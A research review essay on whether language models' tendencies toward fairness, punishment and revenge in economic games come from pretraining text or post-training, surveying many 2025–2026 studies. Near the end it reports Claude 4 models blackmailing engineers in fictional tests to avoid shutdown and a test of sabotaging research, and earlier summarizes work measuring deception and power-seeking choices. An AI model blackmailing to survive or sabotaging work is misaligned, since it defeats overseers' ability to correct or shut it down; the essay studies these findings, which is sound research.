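Even a perfect translation wouldn't separate the effects of the training texts, because one model has learned from all of them and can apply a norm from English novels when it writes in Gujarati. A separate model for each language would be a better test, but *Dango* (2026) notes that web collections in other languages often still contain English, because language-identification software makes mistakes. Its developers built a model that strictly excludes text in a second language, to study how people learn one. Researchers could have several such models play the same games as speakers of their languages, then check whether the models differ from each other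 in the same ways the speakers do.

### Models that have read only old books

The first ultimatum experiment dates from 1982, so a model that has read only older text can't be repeating its results. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design trained on recent web text with the same amount of computation. Researchers could have both models complete a scene like the one in which Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang part of his $10. If talkie's characters refused low offers about as often as its twin's, a model would not need to have read the published experiments to produce this behavior.

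Levine and colleagues report tests of language, arithmetic, general knowledge and simple programming, but no bargaining games. Researchers running such games would have to use talkie's base model, because the chat version could have picked up a modern assistant's idea of fairness in post-training, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied half of its practice conversations. Some later text also got past the date filter, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few stray documents about economic games probably wouldn't produce a whole pattern of refusals, but researchers would need to check whether the model could identify the game.

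Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter about post-training in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens, almost all from books. They instruction-tuned it only on answers made up of words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Testing the tuned version would show whether a model can refuse unfair offers as an assistant without having learned modern ideas about assistants.

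The main obstacle is that these models aren't very capable. TypewriterLM's base version correctly answered 27.9 percent of a set of hard science questions, barely better than guessing among the four options. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that talkie's chat version struggles even with fill-in-the-blank questions. If such a model accepted a tenth of the money, it might not have understood the offer. We also couldn't infer from a refusal how people behaved in 1930, because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, the surviving record is biased in what it preserves of everyday speech and marginalized groups.

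Old text also has the advantage that no chatbot wrote any of it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that current models pass some of their behavior on to later ones through training data that companies generate with them and through what people write about them online. A recent base model may therefore have absorbed some of an earlier assistant's fairness during pretraining. This complicates every comparison between recent base models and their post-trained versions, including the one by Shapira and colleagues.

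### Changing what a model reads

None of these comparisons changes only the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for text about AI. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third and fourth, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a tempting choice and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

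They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. One option was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, seek power or otherwise work against its developers. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to only some of the scenarios, so the researchers could test whether the effect extended to the others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
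|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the increase from 45 to 51 percent is hard to interpret, especially as it disappears in the held-back scenarios. The drop to 9 percent is much too large to result from guessing, and it also appears in the held-back scenarios. Since the models differed only in their pretraining text, the added documents must have caused most of the drop, though Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition.

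All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with ordinary pretraining made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 to 25 percentage points. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to target in post-training. Similarly, a model trained on more revenge stories might become more forgiving after post-training.

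This is the cleanest evidence that pretraining text can cause a disposition that survives post-training. But the study varied text about AI, not text about fairness or revenge, and its documents described AI assistants, the role the model played in the test. Most stories of revenge are about people, and a model might learn from them how people behave without changing how it behaves as an assistant.

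Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, come closer to the question because they varied text about people. They wrote four sets of more than 12,000 documents about people using AI chatbots. The sets matched in task, setting and genre but differed in what the users mostly wanted: to help others, to exploit others, to get ahead honestly, or just to finish the task. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

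In a trust game, each copy of the model had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount tripled on the way, and the other player chose how much to return. The researchers showed each copy a record of ten earlier exchanges in which this player had kept nearly everything. The copy that had read about helpful users still sent $4.30 on average, while the copy that had read about exploitative users sent 8 cents. When a random device with the same record decided how much to return, the second copy sent $7.19. The record gave it equally little reason to expect money back from the device, so protecting its money doesn't fully explain why it sent the player so little.

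The result isn't quite retaliation, since the other player had exploited previous partners, not the model itself. It also didn't fully replicate. After training on text about exploitative users, a second model, OLMo, sent more to the device than to a person ($3.50 against $1.50), but the copy trained on text about helpful users sent the device even more ($6.50). Both copies of Qwen also sent more to strangers without a record than the original model did, so training on text about exploitative people didn't make Qwen send less in general.

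Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on their documents after it had finished post-training, which is very different from spreading the documents through pretraining. Still, the model's beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up 1 percent of the training tokens.

Changing what a model expects from others doesn't always change how it bargains. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on these reactions made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models expect worse treatment in every run, but hardly changed the share they claimed in a negotiation.

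### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would apply the method of Tice and colleagues to fairness and revenge. Researchers would first mark two kinds of material in a pretraining corpus: accounts of people refusing unfair terms or getting even, and descriptions of economic games and their results. They would then pretrain one model on the full corpus, one without the first kind of material, one without the second, and one without either. They would replace the removed text with other text of similar genre and length, so that removing revenge stories didn't also reduce the amount of fiction.

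Suppose the base model trained on all the text refuses half of all low offers in an unfamiliar game. If it learned this from human conduct in general, removing the accounts of refusal and revenge should lower the rate, perhaps to 20 percent, while removing the economics texts should change little. If it was recalling experiments, removing the economics texts should have the larger effect. If all four base models accept nearly everything but refuse after identical post-training, post-training is the cause. If all four base models refuse equally often, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model might learn how insulted people behave from text about pride and justice that no filter would catch.

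Adding text avoids that problem, and it had a larger effect than filtering in the study by Tice and colleagues. Following Kumar and colleagues, researchers could write the same quarrels with different endings, so that the injured person takes revenge in one version, forgives in another and accepts a bad deal in a third. They would then train a separate model on each version. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from documents added only in the last tenth of base-model training, so the models could share the first nine tenths. A full run took them about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so training the four filtered and unfiltered models three times each, to measure how much results vary by chance, would take about 240,000 hours.

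The tests should avoid mentioning proposers, responders and sums of 100 dollars. For example, two farmers might share a well. The first sets the hours, and the second can agree or close the well to both. Researchers could vary what the second farmer gets from closing it, and check beforehand that the model understands the consequences. A test for grudges could have the first farmer cheat once and then share fairly for many seasons. A test for vengefulness could let the second farmer, after being cheated, pay to damage the first's crop in secret, so that the damage would deter nobody.

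Each model should play these games before and after post-training, sometimes as a farmer and sometimes as an AI assistant acting for a farmer. If the extra revenge stories made the model more vengeful as a farmer but not as the assistant, it would have learned that people take revenge without making revenge part of the assistant's character.

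## What does post-training do to these tendencies?

A base model can write as the sister who turns down a tenth of the estate or as the economist who would take it. Post-training makes it write mostly as one assistant. This training usually has several stages, and any of them could strengthen or weaken a tendency to refuse or retaliate, even if the developers didn't have bargaining in mind.

Most post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. In the earlier case, 40 percent of characters are fairness-minded and always reject an offer of 30 percent. Suppose the example answers never mention bargaining but are written in a patient, obliging style that the other characters use four times as often as the fairness-minded ones. If fine-tuning shifts the mix of characters the way a revealing line in a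 prompt does, the odds of rejection fall from 40:60 to 40:240, a rejection rate of about 14 percent. If the examples were instead written in a proud, principled style that the fairness-minded characters use four times as often as the others, the rate would rise to about 73 percent.

Preference training comes next in many models. People, or a program trained to imitate their judgments, compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A common version also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of refusing by

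*e*^(*d*/*β*)

where *d* is how much higher raters score a refusal than an acceptance, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.5 and raters score refusals 1 point lower, a refusal rate of 40 percent falls to 8 percent. If they score refusals 1 point higher, it rises to 83 percent. A mild taste among raters can therefore turn a mixed tendency into something close to a rule. Raters also tend to judge one answer at a time, so they would rarely see the feud that an answer starts twenty rounds later.

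Reward training replaces the raters with an automatic score, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the score were money earned by bargaining with strangers, refusing an offer would earn nothing, and the tendency to refuse would fade. If opponents remembered refusals, refusing might lead to better offers, and the tendency might grow. But much of this training uses mathematics and code, so its effect on bargaining is hard to guess. It might just teach a model to work out the payoffs before it acts.

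### Seven models at three stages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *The Memory Curse*, examined which stage of training makes models cooperate less when they see more past rounds. It tested seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using three versions from each family: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after further training on preferences or rewards.

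Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. The prompt gave a 99 percent chance of another round, and each model wrote a short rationale before choosing. There were seven games, with 84 payoff settings. Four were a public goods game, a trust game, the traveler's dilemma and a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player could give up points so that the others gained some. In the other three, players decided how heavily to use a shared resource, whether to volunteer for a job that needed only one person, and whether to join a project that would fail if too few took part.

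The table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed when the models could see 40 rounds instead of two. It averages six games and leaves out the traveler's dilemma, where players choose from a range of claims.

| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
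| InternLM2 7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B (from Qwen3) | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (from Llama 3.1) | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr 7B (from Mistral) | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the change, adding about 7 points to the average decline. Later training adds about 3 more, but with only seven families that could be chance. The 7-point figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from almost zero to about 14 points.

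Post-training also lowered cooperation in the three-player prisoner's dilemma. With 40 rounds visible, base models gave up points to help the others in 54 percent of decisions. This fell to 14 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10 percent after later training, and the post-trained models earned fewer points as a result. In the traveler's dilemma, however, post-trained models made higher, more cooperative claims than base models on average.

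### Base models that ignore the payoffs

This doesn't establish that post-training amplifies grudges, partly because several of the base models may hardly have been playing the games. Liu and colleagues varied the payoffs in five of the games to make cooperation less and less worthwhile. In five of the seven base models, cooperation fell by at most 1.5 points in any of these games between the most and least favorable payoffs.

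SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99 percent of the time in all five. But in the traveler's dilemma, where the lowest claim is the least cooperative choice, it claimed nearly the lowest amount possible. A model that always picks the same position in a list of options could produce both results, so the high cooperation rates may not reflect generosity. Mistral's base model contributed in the public goods game about 48 percent of the time at every payoff, close to what random choice would produce.

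A player that chooses at a fixed rate usually ignores both the payoffs and the record of past rounds, so its history effect is close to zero. If a decline appears after such a model is fine-tuned, the model may have learned to use the information in its prompt rather than to be vengeful.

That can't be the whole explanation, because two base models did respond to payoffs. OLMo's base model volunteered 83 percent of the time when volunteering meant giving up little and 30 percent when it meant giving up a lot. For Qwen3's base model, the rate fell from 98 to 82 percent. In both families, seeing more history reduced cooperation more after post-training than before. InternLM2 fits neither interpretation well. Its base model didn't respond to payoffs but still cooperated less when it saw more history, and post-training made that decline smaller.

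Models may also cooperate less for reasons other than retaliation. If only one volunteer is needed, three volunteers waste the effort of two, so a group that volunteers less may just be coordinating better. A player can also leave the joint project because it doubts that enough others will join. Because every player is a copy of the same model, a small change in how it reacts to defection alters everything the other copies see afterwards. We therefore can't tell from a fall in average cooperation whether models became quicker to retaliate, slower to make peace or more inclined to defect first.

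### The same past, a different future

To remove that feedback, Liu and colleagues gave different models identical records and asked each for a single decision. They used two versions of the prompt, one stating that this was the final round and the other giving a 99 percent chance of another round.

The prospect of more rounds made models use the shared resource more sparingly, by 6 points in base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after later training. So in this game, post-training apparently made models more sensitive to future rounds. In the public goods game, the effect was close to zero in base models, positive after supervised fine-tuning and negative after later training.

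These figures average over 22 conditions, one with no record and 21 with records that range from friendly to hostile, so they don't show how a model responds to defection. Separate results for each record could show this. In one script, everyone cooperates for 20 rounds and then the other players defect. In another, nobody cooperates for 20 rounds and then everyone does. Models received the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of each script. In the second script, the last 10 rounds contain only cooperation, while the last 40 also include the 20 rounds of defection. If a model cooperated less after receiving all 40 rounds than after receiving only the last 10, it might be holding a grudge or copying its own earlier defections, since the script has it defect along with the others.

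In another test, the researchers either showed the model records from real public goods games or hid them. The table gives the percentage-point change in contributions when the model could see the record.

| Instruction | After supervised fine-tuning | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Another round is likely | −16.3 | −22.0 |
| This is the final round | −15.7 | −12.0 |

Keeping the money always pays more in a final round, whatever the others have done, and punishment can no longer deter anyone. Yet the records still reduced final-round contributions by 12 to 16 points on average. Deterrence can't explain the drop. Resentment could, but so could a habit of matching what others give or of continuing whatever pattern is on the page. The effect also varied enormously between model families. Because the researchers tested only post-trained models, the results can't show whether post-training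 created the response or left an inherited one in place.

### Kinder once, but not for 200 rounds

If raters judge single answers, preference training should affect single decisions most clearly. The next table shows, again in percentage points, how much more often models cooperated after later training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Game | One decision, no history | 200 rounds, 40 visible |
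|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteering | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Joint project | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |

In three games, post-training made models more cooperative in single decisions and less cooperative in repeated play. Only the shift in the volunteering game appeared in all seven model families, so the others are at most suggestive. They fit the finding by Shapira and colleagues that post-trained models predict people best in one-shot games and lose their advantage once players have a history. A developer who tested a model only on isolated dilemmas could easily overestimate how cooperative it is.

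Later training differs between these models, and so do its effects. DeepSeekMath's later stage rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and its contributions in the public goods game fell from 36 to 4 percent. Zephyr was trained on preferences between answers, and its contributions rose from 54 to 89 percent. But the same stage of training lowered Zephyr's cooperation from 27 to 15 percent in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating also lowers the player's own payoff and helps the group. The public goods results alone therefore don't show that training on mathematics makes models selfish and training on preferences makes them generous. Zephyr's results may differ between the two games partly because the group usually gained more from each contribution in the public goods game.

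Nvidia released versions of Nemotron-Cascade from several points in its training, which lets us follow the process further. Liu and colleagues tested seven of these versions, using slightly different payoff settings from the main experiment.

| Training completed | Cooperation with 40 rounds visible | Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −10.6 |
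| Preference training | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Rewards for following instructions | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| Rewards for mathematics | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Rewards for programming | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Rewards for repairing software | 54.3% | −10.4 |

Cooperation was lowest after preference training, which might be expected to make a model more agreeable. It rose by 17 points when the model was trained to obey explicit constraints on its answers, and the later rewards for mathematics and code hardly changed it. Nobody seems to have designed these stages with cooperation in mind. The base model and the finished model showed almost the same level of cooperation, so comparing only those two would miss a swing of nearly 19 points during post-training.

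### Differences between developers

The commercial models that most people use differ even more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and ten games of cooperation. Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters, reshuffled them, and told the models how many rounds there would be.

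The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over time, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. It rose in Google's Flash series, from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 28 percent in 2.5 and 57 percent in 3.

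As with the cutoffs in the ultimatum game, the human text these models presumably share can't explain such a range. Affonso attributes it mainly to post-training, which is plausible, particularly for neighboring versions from one developer. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 48 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 percent of the time and 3.1 Pro 36 percent. The human text behind these models seems unlikely to have changed enough between versions to cause such shifts. But Affonso tested no base models, and the versions may also differ in size, in their mix of pretraining text and in how much of that text other models generated. *COOPSHIFT* is better evidence that post-training can move cooperation this far because it compares training stages, although it covers only small models.

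Part of the range also comes from differences in the models' opponents. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played both each other and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The nine larger models played only the programs, once in each combination. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, compared with 50 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's and Haiku had responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time instead of 40, closing roughly a third of the gap between the two models. This correction is rough because a model's own choices influence how often its opponents cooperate. The trends among OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models are more reliable, since those models all played in the larger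 group.

For retaliation, the most useful figures show how often a model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
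| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Twenty of the 25 models cooperated less than 10 percent of the time after a defection. The models differed far more in how they treated a cooperative opponent. So whatever these developers did differently changed how readily a model returns cooperation more than how readily it forgives a defection. GPT-5 Nano isn't really retaliating when it defects after a defection, because it defects against everyone. Unusually, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with opponents that had just defected than with those that had just cooperated.

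Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated right after a defection. But tit-for-tat never does either, and it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. A measure based only on the previous round therefore can't distinguish tit-for-tat from a grudge. Models with similar cooperation rates also fall into different groups. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179. GPT-4.1 meets the stated thresholds for a grudge-holder but has a different label.

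The models differ more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when nobody could punish it any more. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56 percent of the time in round nine and 57 percent in round ten. Both models had been through post-training, but Gemini was far more sensitive to the end of the game.

### Where the training stops

Few developers are likely to have trained their models on betrayal in repeated games, so it matters how models behave in situations that post-training didn't cover. After its Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, Anthropic considered three explanations: post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior had emerged from training on unrelated tasks, or safety training had gaps and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.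 *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gaps were largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests let the model act on its own with software tools. According to the paper, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would.

Their most direct evidence comes from a test where the AI could sabotage research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude, as if the good behavior belonged to one character. They also trained a base model on new stories about well-behaved AIs, and it misbehaved less after the same chat training. This shows that expectations from text matter, but it is weaker evidence of what originally caused the misbehavior, since a remedy can work without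 undoing the cause.

Blackmailing someone to survive is different from taking revenge, but the same reasoning would apply to revenge. If post-training barely covers how to treat someone who has cheated the model, the model may continue the scene as human stories do. Inherited vengefulness would then show up least in ordinary chats, where developers train and test most, and more in long tasks, unfamiliar roles or prompts that give the model another name.

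How far training carries over depends a great deal on what it contains. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient training data was quite unlike the tests. Conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice lowered the rate to about 1 percent. Examples resembling the tests took about 28 times as much text to achieve the same result.

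The advice data also did better than the direct examples on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training a model to forgive in the prisoner's dilemma might likewise work very well in that game and change little elsewhere.

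The researchers also used a language model to generate about 12,000 stories about AI characters with what they call good "mental health", shown for example by setting boundaries, keeping self-criticism in check and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act, cut misbehavior in the tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the calmness mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect. This part of the work is more closely related to resentment than the rest, but they didn't test whether the model became slower to retaliate.

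In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reward training aimed at harmlessness. But the model did not fully identify with the character it had read about. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* describes several methods whose effects didn't generalize along with the few whose effects did. For retaliation, a fair test would be to train a model to advise people who have been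 cheated, without mentioning games, and then betray the model itself, once as the assistant and once under another name.

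## Do models punish less when they reason first?

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might stop them from acting on a tendency to punish that they copied from people. Suppose a model has 100 points in a game where one player takes points from another, and it can spend 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. If it answers at once, it may punish the taker because people in its training text often do. If it first writes that punishing would leave it with 94 points, it may do nothing.

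Reasoning need not have this effect, though. Suppose again that 40 of 100 characters are fairness-minded and reject an offer of 30 percent, while the other 60 accept it. Before answering, 20 percent of the fairness-minded characters and 60 percent of the others mention what rejecting the offer would cost. Of the 44 who mention the cost, 8 (18 percent) reject the offer. Of the 56 who don't, 32 (57 percent) reject it. The overall rate is still 40 percent, so a model that reasoned as these characters do would reject the offer as often as before.

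For the overall rate of punishment to fall, something else has to change. Asking the model to reason may lead it to adopt a more calculating character. The model may also notice a cost when it calculates that it misses when it answers at once. Or training may have taught the model to reason about payoffs and little else.

Psychologists have proposed a similar effect in people. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they think it over. They called this "spontaneous giving and calculated greed". Other researchers dispute this conclusion. For example, Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni reported in 2016 that extreme time pressure makes people more selfish.

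The hypothesis also covers giving. People can have reasons to punish, too. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) attributes some rejections in the ultimatum game to moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. This helps explain why people tend to reject offers lower than those they would make themselves.

### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning from four developers. Each model played six one-shot games 100 times. Three of the games measured cooperation and three measured punishment:

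- In the ultimatum game, the model stated the lowest offer it would accept. (The results table calls this an acceptance rate, but the prompt asks for a minimum.)
- In second-party punishment, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. It could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner.
- In third-party punishment, the model could pay the same price to punish a player who had taken points from someone else.

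Each cell of the table gives the result for the model without reasoning, then the result with reasoning. Li and Shirado describe the Claude results as differences in direction.

| Models | Second-party punishment (of 100) | Third-party punishment (of 100) | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 | 10.0%, 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 74 | 100, 81 | 9.2%, 7.6% |
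| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 | 10.0%, 21.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | less with reasoning | more with reasoning | higher with reasoning |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less in all three games, though the drop in the lowest offers they accepted in the ultimatum game could be due to chance. With reasoning, the DeepSeek and Claude models punished less when they were the victim, but they punished more as bystanders and required higher offers in the ultimatum game.

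o1 spent the 6 points to punish in 59 of 100 third-party trials, which a pure payoff-maximizer would never do. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but it punished the taker every time, and its average cutoff in the ultimatum game was about the same as the human average.

GPT-4o punished 98 times as a bystander but only 13 times as the victim. Someone who wanted revenge would punish more as the victim, so the fall in bystander punishments from 98 to 59 looks more like weaker norm enforcement than weaker vengefulness.

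The design may also exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Every printed prompt with two choices lists the generous or punishing one first, as Option A. A model that favors the first option when it answers immediately would seem both generous and punitive, and would seem to lose both traits if reasoning made it compare the options. Option order did make a large difference in Bin Tareaf's benchmark. But a preference for the first option can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o mostly chose Option B in the second-party game.

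A second problem is that o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as in whether it reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner comparison because extended thinking is a setting within one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude cooperated in 100 trials with the setting off and 96 with it on, while GPT-4o cooperated in 95 trials and o1 in 16.

Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o, though only in the public goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 58 percent. So reasoning can have a large effect within one model. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they could add a goal as well as work out the payoffs. In one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions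 had not told the model to maximize its own payoff.

### Choosing whether to allow punishment

In those games the model could punish but couldn't choose the rules. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose in each round of a public goods game between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without these sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the group's contributions grew by 60 percent before its members shared them equally. A member of the sanctioning group could then spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take away 3.

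The researchers compared the models with the people in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. In the table, the share of people who chose the sanctioning group comes from the final rounds.

| Player | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per 100 rewards | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 166 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 6 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 5 | 14.3 |
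| GPT-4o | 98% | 0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 50 | 14.9 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 60 | 5.4 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 8 | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 22 | 9.3 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 71 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 88 | 12.6 |

Most of the reasoning models joined the sanctioning group less often than the other models did, and all of them contributed less. But punishments usually made up a larger share of their sanctions. People punished far more, relative to rewards, than any of the models did.

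The three o3-mini rows are especially useful because they vary the reasoning effort within one model. If more reasoning led the model to see punishment as a waste of tokens, the ratio of punishments to rewards should fall from low to high effort. Instead, it rose from 22 to 88 punishments per 100 rewards. This is weak evidence, partly because the high-effort result comes from a single run. The ratio also doesn't show how often agents punished. A reward costs 1 token and gives the other player 1, so the pair gains nothing overall, and an agent that calculates carefully might stop rewarding before it stops punishing. The ratio would then rise even if the agent punished no more often.

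Agents also gave reasons other than the price for avoiding sanctions. They cited a wish to keep things simple 27 percentage points more often in groups where cooperation declined than in groups where it grew. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent running on Mixtral that decided against punishing because punishment might start a cycle of retaliation.

Reasoning can also support punishment, for example when others are watching. In the simulations in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), bystanders punished 16 percentage points less often when nobody would find out. Li and Shirado told models that future interaction was uncertain and didn't mention an audience, so a model could reasonably decide either way.

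### Models from 2026

Newer reasoning models still retaliate, at least when doing so doesn't lower their immediate payoff. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91.2 percent of the time with a generous partner and 17.7 percent with one that exploited them. Defecting against an exploiter also earns more in that round, so this isn't costly punishment, and a model that reasoned only about immediate payoffs would still defect.

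The same study included a game in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The reasoning models almost always cooperated, while the older models without reasoning often did not. Some of the older models' apparent retaliation may therefore be a failure to understand the payoffs. As de Melo and colleagues point out, the newer models also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

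Turning reasoning on or off in a single model seems to matter less. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with thinking and 39.8 percent without. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with thinking and 28.5 percent without. But these figures only measure cooperation, and a model could cooperate as often as before while becoming less willing to pay to punish.

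### A shallow tendency or a trained habit?

One explanation for the OpenAI and Google results is that models punish wrongdoers because they learned from text that people do, and stop when their own reasoning shows that punishing loses them points and gains them nothing in return. The other is that reward training has given reasoning models a habit of maximizing payoffs, and their written reasoning merely expresses that habit.

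*Sparks of Rationality* gives some support to the first explanation. When models such as Qwen3 chose between a gamble and a sure amount without thinking first, their choices often barely depended on which option was worth more on average. With thinking turned on, the same models usually chose the more valuable option. So reasoning can make payoffs count for more without any change in training. This may be why Llama 3.3 70B almost stopped cooperating in a long trust game when Liu and colleagues had it reason first. But nobody has wronged the model in a gamble, so these choices don't show whether a model that had been wronged would still want to punish after weighing the payoffs.

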